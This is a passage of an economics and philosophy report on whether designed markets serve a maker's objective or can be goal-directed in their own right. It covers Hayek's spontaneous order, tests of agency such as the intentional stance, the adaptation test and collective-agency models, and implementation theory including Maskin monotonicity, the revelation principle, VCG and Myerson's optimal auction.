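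The legal scholar John Hasnas answered that the difference is plain, because constructed orders have a designated final decision maker and spontaneous orders don't. Sandefur doubted that anyone could identify this person, since a chief executive answers to a board, the board to shareholders, and the shareholders to a stock market that responds to what millions of customers buy. He also asked whether the pattern of hiring and promotion at Wal-Mart was constructed or spontaneous, given that the head office had chosen to leave those decisions to store managers.

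Two other replies conceded more. The economist Daniel Klein agreed that people can apply the distinction at different scales, but said that some scales matter more than others, and that Hayek as a political thinker often used "spontaneous" simply to mean freer. Caldwell admitted that Hayek gave no criteria for deciding when to trust evolved rules and when to change them. He also pointed out, in Sandefur's favour, that the third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* proposes a model constitution, which is a clear case of rational construction. But he thought this fell well short of showing that nobody can tell the two orders apart. Paris gets fed every day although no one plans it, and he thought people could recognise such an order when they saw it.

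Sandefur's objection seriously weakens Hayek's politics, since a reformer can't work out which reforms to make from praise for spontaneous orders. It matters less to the question of who owns a designed market's objective, because such a market usually has a boundary, with a rulebook, an operator and a list of people who may take part. Once that boundary is fixed, whether one ranking of ends governs what happens inside it is a question of fact.

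Hasnas's test also improves if one asks what the final decision is about. A stock exchange's board makes the final decision on the rules, but nobody makes the final decision on who buys what. At the clearinghouse, the board sets the rules and the program determines the placements, although it uses only the participants' lists and each hospital decides whom to rank. A ride-hailing company controls both the rules and most of the terms of each trip. The distinction between made and spontaneous orders is still a matter of degree, as Sandefur would say, but it no longer depends on the observer.

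### Is market design applied Hayek?

Hayek attacked what he called constructivism, the belief that people can redesign social institutions to suit their purposes. Market designers seem to be doing that. A reader of the economics blog *Knowledge Problem* wondered how anyone could invoke Hayek while proposing to design markets. In *Market Design As Applied Hayekian Insight*, Giberson asked instead how anyone could talk about designing a market without mentioning Hayek.

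Giberson's main example is the New York Stock Exchange. It began with an agreement among brokers and merchants in 1792, and none of them planned the exchange of 2007. But somebody designed each step in between, so human action without an overall design consists of many small designs. Designers ask about incentives and scattered knowledge, for example whether to trade continuously or collect orders and match them at intervals. He also quotes a lecture in which Hayek says that a reformer can improve inherited rules "bit by bit", but only to solve a definite problem and without the freedom to lay down any rule he likes.

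Giberson extends the argument to markets in pollution permits, which economists proposed as an alternative to having regulators tell factories what equipment to use. Suppose two factories each emit 10 tonnes of a gas and the government wants to reduce the total to 18. One factory can cut its emissions for $20 a tonne and the other for $50. If the government orders each to cut one tonne, the total cost is $70. If it gives each factory nine one-tonne permits and lets them trade, the first cuts two tonnes for $40 and sells its spare permit to the second. The government doesn't need to know which factory can cut emissions more cheaply.

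The example supports Giberson on the use of knowledge, but a permit market is more than a small repair to an inherited rule, because someone has created a new kind of property and decided how much of it will exist. The political scientist Gus diZerega generalizes this point in *Developing Hayekian Insights on Social Science* (2025). He argues that a market can determine how people exchange rights, but not what those rights are or which of them may be sold. The American South before the Civil War had a market in human beings, and ending it took a war and a change in the law. diZerega assigns these decisions about rights to democracy, which he regards as another spontaneous order.

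diZerega's own definition of spontaneous order fits designed markets better than Hayek's does. He reserves the term for systems in which people pursue their own projects under explicit, impersonal rules that are open in principle to everyone, and in which a single standard signal, such as price, shows them how they are doing. He therefore excludes language, whose rules are mostly unspoken, and the common law, in which only judges participate. By this definition, an exchange with a written rulebook is a better example than the common law, which Hayek admired. The match is harder to classify because it has explicit rules but no prices, and most applicants take part only once.

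The case against calling market design Hayekian rests on Hayek's objection to interference. He approved of revising general rules, but held that a government can never improve a spontaneous order by adding separate commands about what particular members should do, because they act on knowledge that it lacks. Many designed markets include something close to such commands. The discount that steers licences towards small firms is milder than an order to sell to them, but it still reflects a view about who should win. Hayek might have preferred to sell the licences under uniform rules and have the government help small firms openly, with tax money.

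The economists Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi (2017), in *Friedrich Hayek and the Market Algorithm*, admire Hayek's picture of the market as a system that processes information no single person holds, but they deny that his case for leaving markets largely unregulated follows from it. Traders who learn from prices can also copy one another's mistakes, and panic can spread through the market. Hayek's account of prices plays down this problem. An exchange that halts trading after a sharp fall is applying a general rule to it.

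According to Norman Barry's *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, Carl Menger, who founded the school of economics that Hayek later joined, thought that a law's value depends on its usefulness and not on its origin, and that legislation had often improved the common law. If he was right, we can't tell whether a market is good or bad just from knowing that it was designed.

### Rules aimed at one total

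Hayek's view works best for a market like the stock exchange, where the rules are general, the operator doesn't care who gets what, and thousands of people use the same rules for unrelated ends. Nobody has ranked those ends, so the market has no objective to find. His view also fits the permit market, which has a measured total, as long as that total is a limit. Once emissions are down to 18 tonnes, the government has no reason to care which factory produced them or what it was making.

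A market is different when someone runs it to make a total as large as possible. Suppose a ride-hailing company judges every change to its rules by the number of trips people complete in a week. A driver would like her last trip of the day to end near her home. If sending her across the city adds to the total, the company has a reason to raise the fare on that trip until she accepts. The company counts her wish to get home only as a cost of getting one more trip from her. The market then has a single ranking of ends, and by Hayek's definition it is closer to an economy than to a catallaxy.

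Hayek seems not to have expected this combination. He thought that anyone who wanted to direct the particulars of a complex order would have to issue commands, and would fail for lack of knowledge. The company has much of that knowledge. It makes each person a separate offer instead of setting a general rule, and the offer is not a command because the driver may refuse it.

A Hayekian can reply that the company is simply a firm. Hayek had no objection to firms, which he regarded as made orders competing within a wider spontaneous order, and drivers and riders can leave for a rival if there is one. But a Hayekian who replies this way can no longer claim that the company's own marketplace has no objective, because on Hayek's account a made order has its maker's objective, here the company's.

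## The view that a market can be goal-directed in its own right

On Hayek's account, a market either serves its maker's objective or has none. Some philosophers and computer scientists allow that a market could have a goal that neither its maker nor its traders hold. They define goals by how a system behaves, and especially by how it would behave if its circumstances changed, so they don't need to claim that markets think. By this definition, a market might have a goal for the same reason that a mouse or a chess program does.

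### Predicting a market by its goal

Few people could work out a chess program's next move from its code, but a decent player can often guess it by assuming that the program is trying to win. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises his idea of an agent as a system whose behaviour we can usefully understand as trying to optimise an objective. For Dennett, if assuming that a system has a goal predicts its behaviour best, there is no deeper fact about whether it really has that goal.

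Markets are good candidates for being treated as goal-directed because their details are so hard to follow. Nobody could predict a double auction by tracing every trader's guesses, but someone who assumed that the auction was trying to move goods from low-cost sellers to high-value buyers would have predicted its efficiency to within 10 percentage points in every one of Gode and Sunder's markets where the traders avoided losses. Similarly, if a city caps rents, landlords may start charging for the keys or let flats only to tenants who will do their own repairs. Without knowing any of the landlords, a forecaster could foresee much of this by expecting flats to keep going to the people who would give most for them.

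However, we can predict the same things by assuming that landlords want money, and we can also predict which landlords will do them. The assumption about the auction also fails when the traders are unsuitable, as GPT-5.4 was. Under the intentional stance, a market has a goal only when attributing that goal to it gives better predictions than the traders' own motives do, which is usually when the forecaster knows little about the traders.

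### Target, measurement and correction

Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things that Norbert Wiener and Ross Ashby helped to found, offers a more mechanical criterion. A system has a goal if it adapts its behaviour to reach it. In the simplest case, the system compares a measurement with a target and corrects the difference. A thermostat set to 20 degrees measures the room's temperature and turns the heater on when the room is colder than that.

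An auction with rising prices has all three parts. Suppose the auctioneer of Ana's painting starts at $1,000 and raises the price while more than one bidder remains. The target is a single bidder, the measurement is a count of raised hands, and the correction is a higher price. Cleo drops out at about $4,000 and Ben at about $7,000, and the price stops there.

This criterion implies that one auction can have a goal while another with the same result doesn't, which seems odd. In a sealed second-price auction, the seller opens the bids and does one calculation, with no correction, yet Ana gets the painting for the same price. The criterion also doesn't settle which effect is the goal. The auctioneer's procedure leaves one bidder, identifies the person who values the painting most, and raises money for the seller.

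### Would the rule change?

Kenton and colleagues, mostly from the AI company DeepMind, look instead at why a system behaves as it does. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This report calls that criterion the adaptation test. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block water as well as a plug does, but it fails the test because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would probably pass, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices.

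By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, because its rule for responding to the temperature stays the same. If the designers had known about the change, however, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. For most AI programs that learn by trial and error and then stop learning, they likewise consider the training process an agent, but generally not the finished program. They conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them.

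The main example shows how the test works. A mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way one time in four, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Going right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time and going left 30 per cent, so the mouse should go right. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times in four, going left becomes the better choice. If the mouse starts going left after enough trips to find this out, its rule depends on the effects of its moves, and it passes the test.

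To apply the test to a market, the experimenter first chooses a decision. For a gallery that auctions prints, each to one interested buyer, the decision could be the reserve price. If half the buyers value a print at $10 and half at $4, a reserve of $10 sells half the prints and brings in an average of $5 per print, while a reserve of $4 sells them all and brings in $4 per print. The gallery's rulebook sets the reserve at $10.

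The next step is to change what the decision causes. Suppose tastes shift, and only one buyer in four still values a print at $10. A reserve of $10 now brings in $2.50 on average, while a reserve of $4 still brings in $4. The rulebook still sets the reserve at $10, so it fails the test, as the thermostat does. If the gallery's owner hears about the shift, she will probably lower the reserve to $4, so the auction passes when it includes her.

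Two further experiments can reveal what the owner is after. In the first, the sales pay for exhibitions, and a donor promises to fund the exhibitions whatever the sales bring in. If the owner stops adjusting the reserve price to suit the buyers, she wanted revenue only to pay for the exhibitions. If she carries on, she wants the money for some other reason. In the second, the auctioneer ignores the reserve price, and the owner knows it. If the price she sets still changes with buyers' tastes, perhaps because she copies it from a trade magazine, she isn't choosing it for its effects.

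### Counting the bidders

The bidders adapt too, and this supports the view better than the gallery does. Suppose the seller of Ana's painting switches to a first-price auction. Ana used to bid 10 and will now bid less, and so will Ben and Cleo. In theory, if each knows only the range that everyone's value comes from, they lower their bids in the same way and the painting still goes to Ana. The result is still efficient under the new rule, although nobody in the room was aiming for that.

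The same kind of experiment shows what the bidders were aiming for. Suppose a sponsor pays each bidder a fixed fee and takes on their gains and losses. Their bids still decide who gets the painting, but the bidders have no reason to adjust those bids when the pricing rule changes. They had been adjusting them to protect their own profits, and efficiency was a by-product. Kenton and colleagues' method would therefore identify only the three bidders as agents, each pursuing profit, and would find no separate agent pursuing efficiency.

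However, the answer depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if a model leaves out what an agent cares about, their method will pick out that thing's direct causes instead. Who gets the painting is a direct cause of the bidders' profits, so an analyst who left out the profits would conclude that the bidders cared about who got the painting. It is unclear whether that would be a mistake or just a coarser description of the same auction.

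### When many agents behave like one

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives conditions under which a group can legitimately be described as a single agent. One of its examples is a market of buyers and sellers, which might seem to act as one although its members have different objectives. The method compares a detailed causal model, in which every member of the group makes decisions, with a simple one, in which a single agent makes one decision in pursuit of one goal. A translation matches changes in the detailed model with changes in the simple one. The group is a collective agent if the simple model faithfully summarises the detailed one, so that the single agent responds to each translated change just as the members jointly respond to the original.

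Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to a common design for AI programs that learn from rewards. One part, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the other, the actor, takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic aims to predict accurately and the actor aims to score well with the critic, so neither pursues the reward. If action A brings a reward 60 per cent of the time and action B 40 per cent, the critic learns these figures and the actor picks A. If the figures are reversed, the critic's predictions change and the actor picks B. A single agent that wanted the reward would do the same, however the figures changed, and they prove that modelling the program as such an agent is faithful. Anyone who thinks that a market could have a goal its traders lack can point to this program as a precedent.

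They also prove that if no member's rule ever changes in response to anything around it, the group can't be an agent except in a trivial sense. The proof assumes that every change in the simple model corresponds to some possible change in the detailed one, and that the translation between the models keeps the group's different possible observations distinct. Any two situations in the simple model then have counterparts in the detailed one. The members follow the same rules in both counterparts, so the group responds to what it observes in the same way in both situations. A non-trivial agent would have to respond differently in at least one pair of situations.

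Gode and Sunder's random traders are such members, because nothing around them changes the range from which they draw their prices. A market of these traders can be highly efficient, but by this proof it can't be a collective agent that pursues efficiency.

Even members who do respond may fail to act as one. Suppose two partners share their profits, and each has to choose between an old exchange and a new one. They make $2 if both choose the new one, $1 if both choose the old one and nothing if they split up. (Jørgensen and colleagues use the same payoffs but not the exchange example.) If each partner makes the best response to what the other is doing, both can stay at the old exchange for good, since moving alone earns nothing. A single agent would move both to the new one. The one-agent model therefore gets the partners' behavior wrong, even though they want the same thing. It would be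 right if each partner chose on the assumption that the other would follow.

### Countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues measured how well a one-agent model fits under three voting rules. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and its citizens benefit from their own country's pollution but suffer from the world's total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and worked out how the votes would change. They then treated each country as a single agent and trained a neural network to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the country's preferences. They trained the network on 1,000 sets of changes and tested it on another 500.

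The first voting rule, called VCG, extends Vickrey's auction to public decisions. Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty their best choice, and the country picks the level with the highest total benefit to its citizens. In the median vote, the middle preference wins. Under the random dictator rule, the country picks a citizen at random and does what that citizen wants. The table compares the model's average error, summed over the five countries, with the error from always predicting the pollution level from before any preferences changed.

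| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the unchanging prediction | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The figure for VCG is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers knew beforehand that a one-agent model would fit that rule exactly. The sum of the citizens' preferences has the same mathematical form as the preferences they gave to each country, so the remaining 5 per cent is the network's error. The median vote result is more informative because nothing guaranteed a good fit. The random dictator's poor result partly reflects chance, as no model of preferences can predict which citizen will be drawn.

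Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept with unrealistic assumptions. Still, it suggests that whether a group acts like one agent depends heavily on the rules it uses, since the same citizens looked like five agents under one rule and not under another. In the best case, each country's apparent goal was the total that the voting rule was designed to maximise.

### Wentworth and Soares

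Another argument starts from the fact that inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where he began with less money. Theorists often conclude that a system nobody can exploit must act on a single consistent ranking of outcomes. Financial markets are very hard to exploit, so the AI researcher John Wentworth wondered what their ranking was.

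His first answer was that they don't have one. Suppose two investors own everything in a small market. Shares and bonds cost $1 each, and outsiders will trade any amount at that price. The cautious investor keeps three-quarters of her money in bonds, and the bold one keeps a quarter of his. If she has $80 and he has $20, they hold $65 of bonds between them. If she has $20 and he has $80, they hold $35. The prices and the total wealth are the same in both cases, so no single ranking of portfolios can explain what the market holds. The holdings depend on who happened to get rich earlier. Yet nobody can exploit the market, because each investor turns down any trade that leaves them worse off.

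Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents*, by Wentworth and a co-author, explains that the first answer overlooked contracts. For example, two friends might share a pizza and sometimes get the chance to swap it for another, with either able to veto the swap. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. In between, the first prefers pepperoni, then mushroom, then anchovy, while the second prefers anchovy, then pepperoni, then mushroom. The first would veto swapping mushroom for anchovy, and the second would veto swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Their vetoes don't produce a single ranking of the pizzas. If a veto meant that the pair liked two pizzas equally, they would like mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni equally, but both friends prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

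The friends can do better by agreeing to give up some vetoes. The first friend lets some swaps from mushroom to anchovy go through, and the second lets some from anchovy to pepperoni go through. They draw lots to decide which vetoes to drop, with odds that keep the expected amount of anchovy the same. If 100 evenings would have brought them 40 mushroom pizzas, 30 anchovy and 30 pepperoni, they might now get 30, 30 and 40, which leaves both friends better off. If they give up the two vetoes altogether, the pair has one complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. The post argues that any group with gaps of this kind in its ranking can gain from such a contract. Once no gains are left, the group acts like one agent.

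Wentworth accepted the argument, although he and his co-author call it intuitive and not fully rigorous. It works only if the friends expect the same offers, since otherwise there may be no odds that suit them both, and if their negotiations don't break down. The friends plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. A group could also avoid waste without a fixed ranking, by remembering which pizzas it had given up and refusing anything worse than one of them.

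Most economists deny that a single agent can represent a real market, and the post challenges them to explain why nobody has got rich by arranging the missing contracts. Myerson's model suggests an answer. In it, a mediator has to block some mutually beneficial trades to give both sides a reason to be honest. When traders hide their preferences, gains can go unclaimed for years because nobody is able to collect them.

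Designed markets often forbid such contracts, and for good reason. Bidders in a spectrum auction who agreed on a joint ranking would be a cartel. They might well act as one agent, but their goal would be to pay the government as little as possible.

### Fitting a goal and having one

One objection to all of these tests is that almost anything fits some goal. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that every system makes the best possible choices for an agent that values all outcomes equally, so by that standard the rock in the pipe is an agent. They avoid this by setting aside agents whose behaviour never changes, which excludes the rock but still leaves many possible goals for everything else. When Ana gets the painting, the result fits both the goal of selling to the person who values it most and the goal of selling to anyone who values it at more than $8,000. Only more experiments can distinguish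 the two goals, and real markets rarely allow many.

Another objection is that being able to predict something's behaviour by assuming it has a goal doesn't show that it has one. Someone who can't see the strings will predict Pettit's marionette best by assuming that it wants the bottles upright, but the goal is the puppeteer's. A defender of the intentional stance can reply that the puppet and the puppeteer form one system, which does want the bottles upright. The reply is sound, but if the system includes the person pulling the strings, it is hard to see what goal would belong to the market itself. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that rational, goal-driven behaviour is all there is to agency.

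For List and Pettit, behaviour alone doesn't make a group an agent. In Jørgensen and colleagues' summary, a group is an agent in its own right when it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it and a capacity to process both. Its members don't have to share beliefs or desires. An exchange's list of bids and asks could count as a representation, and its matching program as a way of processing it. A motivating state is harder to find, since a double auction can't measure its own efficiency. The Incentive Auction came closer because its procedure reacted to a shortfall, but the commission had chosen what counted as a shortfall.

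### What the tests find in a fixed auction

The answers for an auction whose rules stay the same depend mostly on what one counts as part of it.

| Test | Rules alone | Rules and bidders | Rules and the seller who chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | No goal needed, as the rules predict every result from the bids | A goal helps forecasters who know little about the bidders | Has the seller's goal |
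| Target and correction | Passes only if the price moves in steps | Same | Passes if the seller checks results |
| Adaptation test | Fails | Each bidder passes, for his or her own profit | Passes, for the seller's goal |
| One-agent model | Fails | Depends on the rules and the bidders | Passes, with the seller as the agent |
| List and Pettit's conditions | Fails, for lack of motivation | Fails unless the bidders organise | Passes if the seller is a person or an organised group |

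The fourth row has the strongest result for the market. In a second-price auction with sensible bidders, the one-agent model should fit very well, for the same reason it fitted the VCG vote. If Ben's value rises to $11,000, he bids that much and wins. If Ana learns that the painting is a copy and worth only $500 to her, she drops her bid and loses. An agent that wanted the painting to go to whichever bidder valued it most would make the same choices, though none of the bidders has that goal.

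If an auction were an agent, it would care only about people who bid. If the highest bidder planned to burn a painting that the whole town would miss, the auction would still sell it to him. A seller who wanted the painting to do the most good would change the rules.

These results assume that the rules stay fixed while the experimenter changes the conditions around them. If the auction's software adjusts the reserve price after each sale based on what that sale earned, the rules alone might pass tests that they fail here.

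## Does a mechanism that implements a goal pursue that goal?

Economists say that a mechanism "implements" a goal when its rules produce the outcome its designer wants, whatever the participants' preferences are. This seems close to pursuing the goal, since Pettit's robot counts as an agent largely because it gets a bottle upright wherever the bottle lies. But whether the mechanism pursues the goal depends largely on what the exact definition of implementation leaves out.

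### What "implements" means

An environment consists of the people involved, the outcomes open to them and the states of the world the designer thinks possible. Each state fixes everyone's preferences. A social choice function assigns the desired outcome to each state. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) describes such a function as embodying a social planner's welfare judgements, so in that account the goal belongs to a person from the start.

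To predict how people will behave in a mechanism, the designer needs an equilibrium concept. The usual one is Nash equilibrium, in which nobody would gain by changing their own move while the others keep theirs.

The mechanism implements the social choice function if, in every state, its equilibrium outcomes are the wanted ones. Maskin (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, splits this into two requirements: every wanted outcome must be an equilibrium outcome, and no equilibrium may have an unwanted outcome. The energy authority's game for Alice and Bob meets both, since its only equilibrium gives oil in state 1 and gas in state 2.

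By definition, a mechanism implements a goal if its equilibrium outcomes match the wanted outcomes in each possible state. The definition doesn't cover how the match came about, or what would happen in a state that the designer left out. Maskin and Sjostrom note that implementation gets easier as the set of possible states gets smaller.

### A goal that no game can implement

A small change to the energy example gives the authority a goal that it can't implement. Bob's ranking is now the same in both states, and Alice's differs only in the order of her last two fuels.

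| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's ranking | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | gas, oil, nuclear, coal |
| Bob's ranking | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | nuclear, oil, coal, gas |
| What the authority wants | oil | nuclear |

The goal isn't silly. The authority might want to give Bob his favourite fuel unless it is Alice's last choice.

If some game achieves this, it must have a pair of moves in state 1 that gives oil and that neither player wants to abandon. Bob's preferences are the same in state 2, so he still has no reason to change his move. Alice would change hers only to get a fuel she prefers to oil. In both states that fuel is gas, and if another move could have got her gas, she would already have made it in state 1. The same pair of moves is therefore an equilibrium in state 2, and the authority gets oil when it wanted nuclear power. The argument applies to every possible game.

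Maskin calls the missing property monotonicity. If the authority wants an outcome in one state, it must still want it in any other state where that outcome hasn't fallen relative to any alternative in anyone's ranking. Here oil falls in nobody's ranking, yet the authority drops it. In the original example, oil fell below both coal and nuclear power in Alice's ranking, so monotonicity allowed the authority to switch to gas.

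Every goal that a mechanism can implement in Nash equilibrium is monotonic. With three or more people, a monotonic goal can be implemented if it also satisfies "no veto power", which requires an outcome to count as wanted whenever everyone except perhaps one person likes it best. A third person helps because a mechanism has to punish people who stray from their prescribed moves. If only Alice and Bob are playing and their moves don't fit together, it may be impossible to tell which of them strayed.

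Theorists have found ways around monotonicity, such as using games played in several steps or requiring the wanted outcome only with a probability close to one. These methods need different assumptions about how people will play. As Maskin and Sjostrom observe, the planner can't choose an equilibrium concept to suit her purposes, because she doesn't control how people actually play.

### The revelation principle

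A designer could invent infinitely many games, but the revelation principle makes the search for the best one manageable. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is another mechanism in which people report their preferences, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and the results are the same.

Suppose Ana and Ben are bidding for a print. Each one's value for it, in thousands of dollars, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and neither value depends on the other. In a first-price auction, if Ben bids half his value, Ana wins with a bid of *b* whenever his value is below 2*b*, which has probability 2*b*. If her value is *v*, her expected gain is 2*b*(*v* − *b*), which is largest when *b* is half of *v*. By symmetry, it is an equilibrium for both to bid half their values.

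Suppose a program sits between the bidders and the auction. It asks Ana and Ben for their values, halves them and submits the results as bids. Honest reports are now an equilibrium, as Myerson (1981) explains in *Optimal Auction Design*. If a bidder could gain by lying to the program, he could have gained in the original auction by "lying to himself", so the original bids wouldn't have been an equilibrium.

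The two auctions have the same results, but in the ordinary one the bidders work out how much to lower their bids, while in the other the program does it by halving the values they report. The difference matters only when something changes that the model left out. If a third bidder joins, the best plan in the ordinary auction is to bid two-thirds of one's value, and experienced bidders will work this out. The program will still halve each report, so its bidders have to adapt too, and Ana would do better to report a third more than her value.

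### What a winner pays for one of two items

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which generalizes Vickrey's auction, is probably the best case for treating a mechanism as pursuing a goal. Suppose a lamp and a rug are for sale.

| | Lamp | Rug | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Ana | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Value to Ben | 4 | 5 | 8 |

Ana and Ben report their values, and the auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total value. Ana gets the lamp and Ben gets the rug, for a total of 11. Each then pays the value the other loses because they are there. Without Ana, Ben would get both items, worth 8 to him, instead of only the rug, worth 5, so Ana pays 3. Without Ben, Ana would get 8 instead of 6, so Ben pays 2. With more bidders, each one pays the highest total value the others could get from the items without her, minus the total they get when she is there.

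Ana's profit is 6 − 3 = 3, which equals the total value of 11 minus the 8 Ben would get without her. Nothing she reports can change that 8, so her profit rises and falls with the total value. If she exaggerates to win both items, she pays 8 for things worth 8 to her and makes no profit. VCG therefore gives each bidder a self-interested reason to want the largest total value.

Ausubel and Milgrom show that the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism makes honesty a dominant strategy whatever the bidders' values are, even for bidders who want only certain combinations of items. They add that, under mild assumptions, VCG is the only mechanism based on reported values that makes honesty dominant, always allocates the items efficiently and never involves payments to or from losers.

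### From efficiency to revenue by changing one number

With only one item, VCG is the second-price auction, in which bidders do best to bid their values. In the example of Ana, Ben and the print, the two bidders' values are random numbers between 0 and 1, so the higher is 2/3 on average and the lower is 1/3. If the print is worth nothing to the seller and there is no reserve price, the expected surplus (the value of the print to whoever gets it) is therefore 2/3, and the expected revenue is 1/3.

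The seller now sets a reserve of 1/2.

| Ana's and Ben's values | How often | Average price with no reserve | Average price with a reserve of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | no sale |
| One below, one above | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both above 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Expected revenue | | 1/3 | 5/12 |

The seller loses a small amount when both values are low and gains a larger amount when only one is high. Her expected revenue rises from 4/12 to 5/12. Expected surplus falls from 8/12 to 7/12, because a quarter of the time the print stays with her and she has no use for it. Ana and Ben's joint profit falls by half, from 4/12 to 2/12.

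Myerson proved that no auction would earn this seller more. His method gives each bidder a priority level, *c*(*t*) = *t* − (1 − *F*(*t*))/*f*(*t*), where *t* is the bidder's value, *F*(*t*) is the probability that such a bidder's value is no higher than *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the density of values at *t*. The print should go to the bidder with the highest level, if that level exceeds the print's value to the seller. If values are uniform between 0 and *b*, the formula reduces to 2*t* − *b*, so the best reserve is *b*/2, regardless of the number of such bidders.

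The priority level measures what a sale to that bidder adds to revenue once everyone has adjusted to it. A sale to someone with a value of 0.4 adds 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. The buyer pays something, but a rule that let people with low values buy would also let people with high values pay less. With a single bidder, a seller who is sure to sell earns almost nothing, because the bidder will never report more than a tiny value. If she refuses to sell for less than 1/2, she earns 1/4 on average.

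Two sellers with different objectives can thus run auctions that differ only in their reserve price, and the reserve price alone doesn't reveal which objective a seller has. An owner who valued the print at 1/2 and cared only about efficiency would also set a reserve of 1/2, because she should sell only to somebody who values it more than she does. An owner who valued it equally but cared only about profit would set the reserve at 3/4. A second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 can therefore serve efficiency for one owner and profit for another.

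### When the values double

Suppose the artist becomes famous, so that Ana's and Ben's values are uniform between 0 and 2. The best reserve under Myerson's formula is then 1.

| Reserve | Expected revenue | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

The old reserve price earns 0.75 when 0.83 is available, and it will keep doing so for as long as the auction runs, so by the adaptation test the rules are not pursuing revenue.

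Yet the auction still implements the same social choice function. Myerson notes that the payments in his auction don't depend on the probabilities the seller assumed, so a mistake about them gives bidders no reason to lie. The print still goes to the highest bidder with a value above 1/2, at the price the rules set. That function was the best one for revenue when values ran from 0 to 1, but it no longer is, and Myerson gives the usual "garbage-in, garbage-out" warning about his method.

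Before the artist became famous, the auction earned the maximum possible revenue and realised 88 per cent of the possible surplus. Afterwards it earned 90 per cent of the maximum revenue and realised 98 per cent of the possible surplus. Someone who first saw the auction then would reasonably guess that the seller had chosen its rules for efficiency.

### How far the robustness goes

The auction with no reserve is a harder case for anyone who denies that mechanisms pursue goals. It gives the print to whoever values it more, whatever the two values are, so it still does this after the range doubles, under the same rules. Its designer didn't need to estimate what the bidders would pay. VCG does the same for any number of items. If pursuing a goal just means reaching it from a very wide range of starting points, VCG pursues efficiency better than many people pursue their goals.

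Those starting points, however, differ only in the values of bidders who act separately, under their own names and for their own profit. Ausubel and Milgrom give an example in which one bidder poses as two. One company would pay $2 billion for a pair of spectrum licences and has no use for just one. A rival values one licence at $0.5 billion and the pair at $1 billion, so it ought to lose. But it enters the auction as two companies, each of which bids $2 billion for a single licence. The reported values total $4 billion if the licences are split and $2 billion if they are kept together, so the auctioneer splits them. Neither invented company appears to make any other bidder worse off, so the rival gets both licences for nothing.

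Every step follows the rules, and half of the possible value is lost. If the same companies came back the next day, the rules would produce the same result. An official trying to allocate spectrum efficiently would start checking who owned the bidders.

VCG's success also depends mostly on the bidders' own aims, so it can fail when those aims are different. If Ben cares less about the rug than about making Ana pay as much as possible, he can overstate how much he would like both items. This raises the price she pays, but if he overstates too much, he wins the lamp, which is worth less to him than to her.

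A system can pursue a goal without doing everything itself. A manager who pays her sales staff a commission relies on their wish for money, but she is clearly pursuing sales. If the staff start booking fake orders, she is likely to notice and can change the scheme. A fixed mechanism also provides incentives, but it has no counterpart to the manager who could notice such a problem and change them.

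### Equilibria that miss the goal

Many mechanisms don't fully meet the definition of implementation, because they have other equilibria besides the intended one. The revelation principle doesn't rule these out, since it guarantees only that honesty is one of the equilibria. Even the second-price auction has bad equilibria. Suppose Ben always bids 1 and Ana always bids 0. Neither can gain by changing, because Ben gets the print for free and Ana would have to pay 1 to win it, which is at least as much as it is worth to her. So the print goes to Ben even when Ana values it more.

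Such a pair of strategies may be less far-fetched than it seems, even though Ana has nothing to lose by bidding her value. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) point out that many mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy have several Nash equilibria, some with the wrong outcome. According to *Secure Implementation Experiments*, only a subset of these mechanisms have no Nash equilibria other than the dominant-strategy ones. Saijo and his coauthors also cite experiments, including some with second-price auctions, in which very few people reported their true values.

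Myerson describes a more tempting example. Each of two bidders values an object at either 10 or 100, and two-thirds of the time their values are the same. If both report 100, one of them, chosen at random, buys the object for 100. If only one reports 100, that bidder buys it for 100 and the other pays 30 and gets nothing. If both report 10, one receives 15 in cash, and the other receives 5 and the object. Reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and the seller then earns 70 on average, which equals the average of the higher of the two bidders' values.

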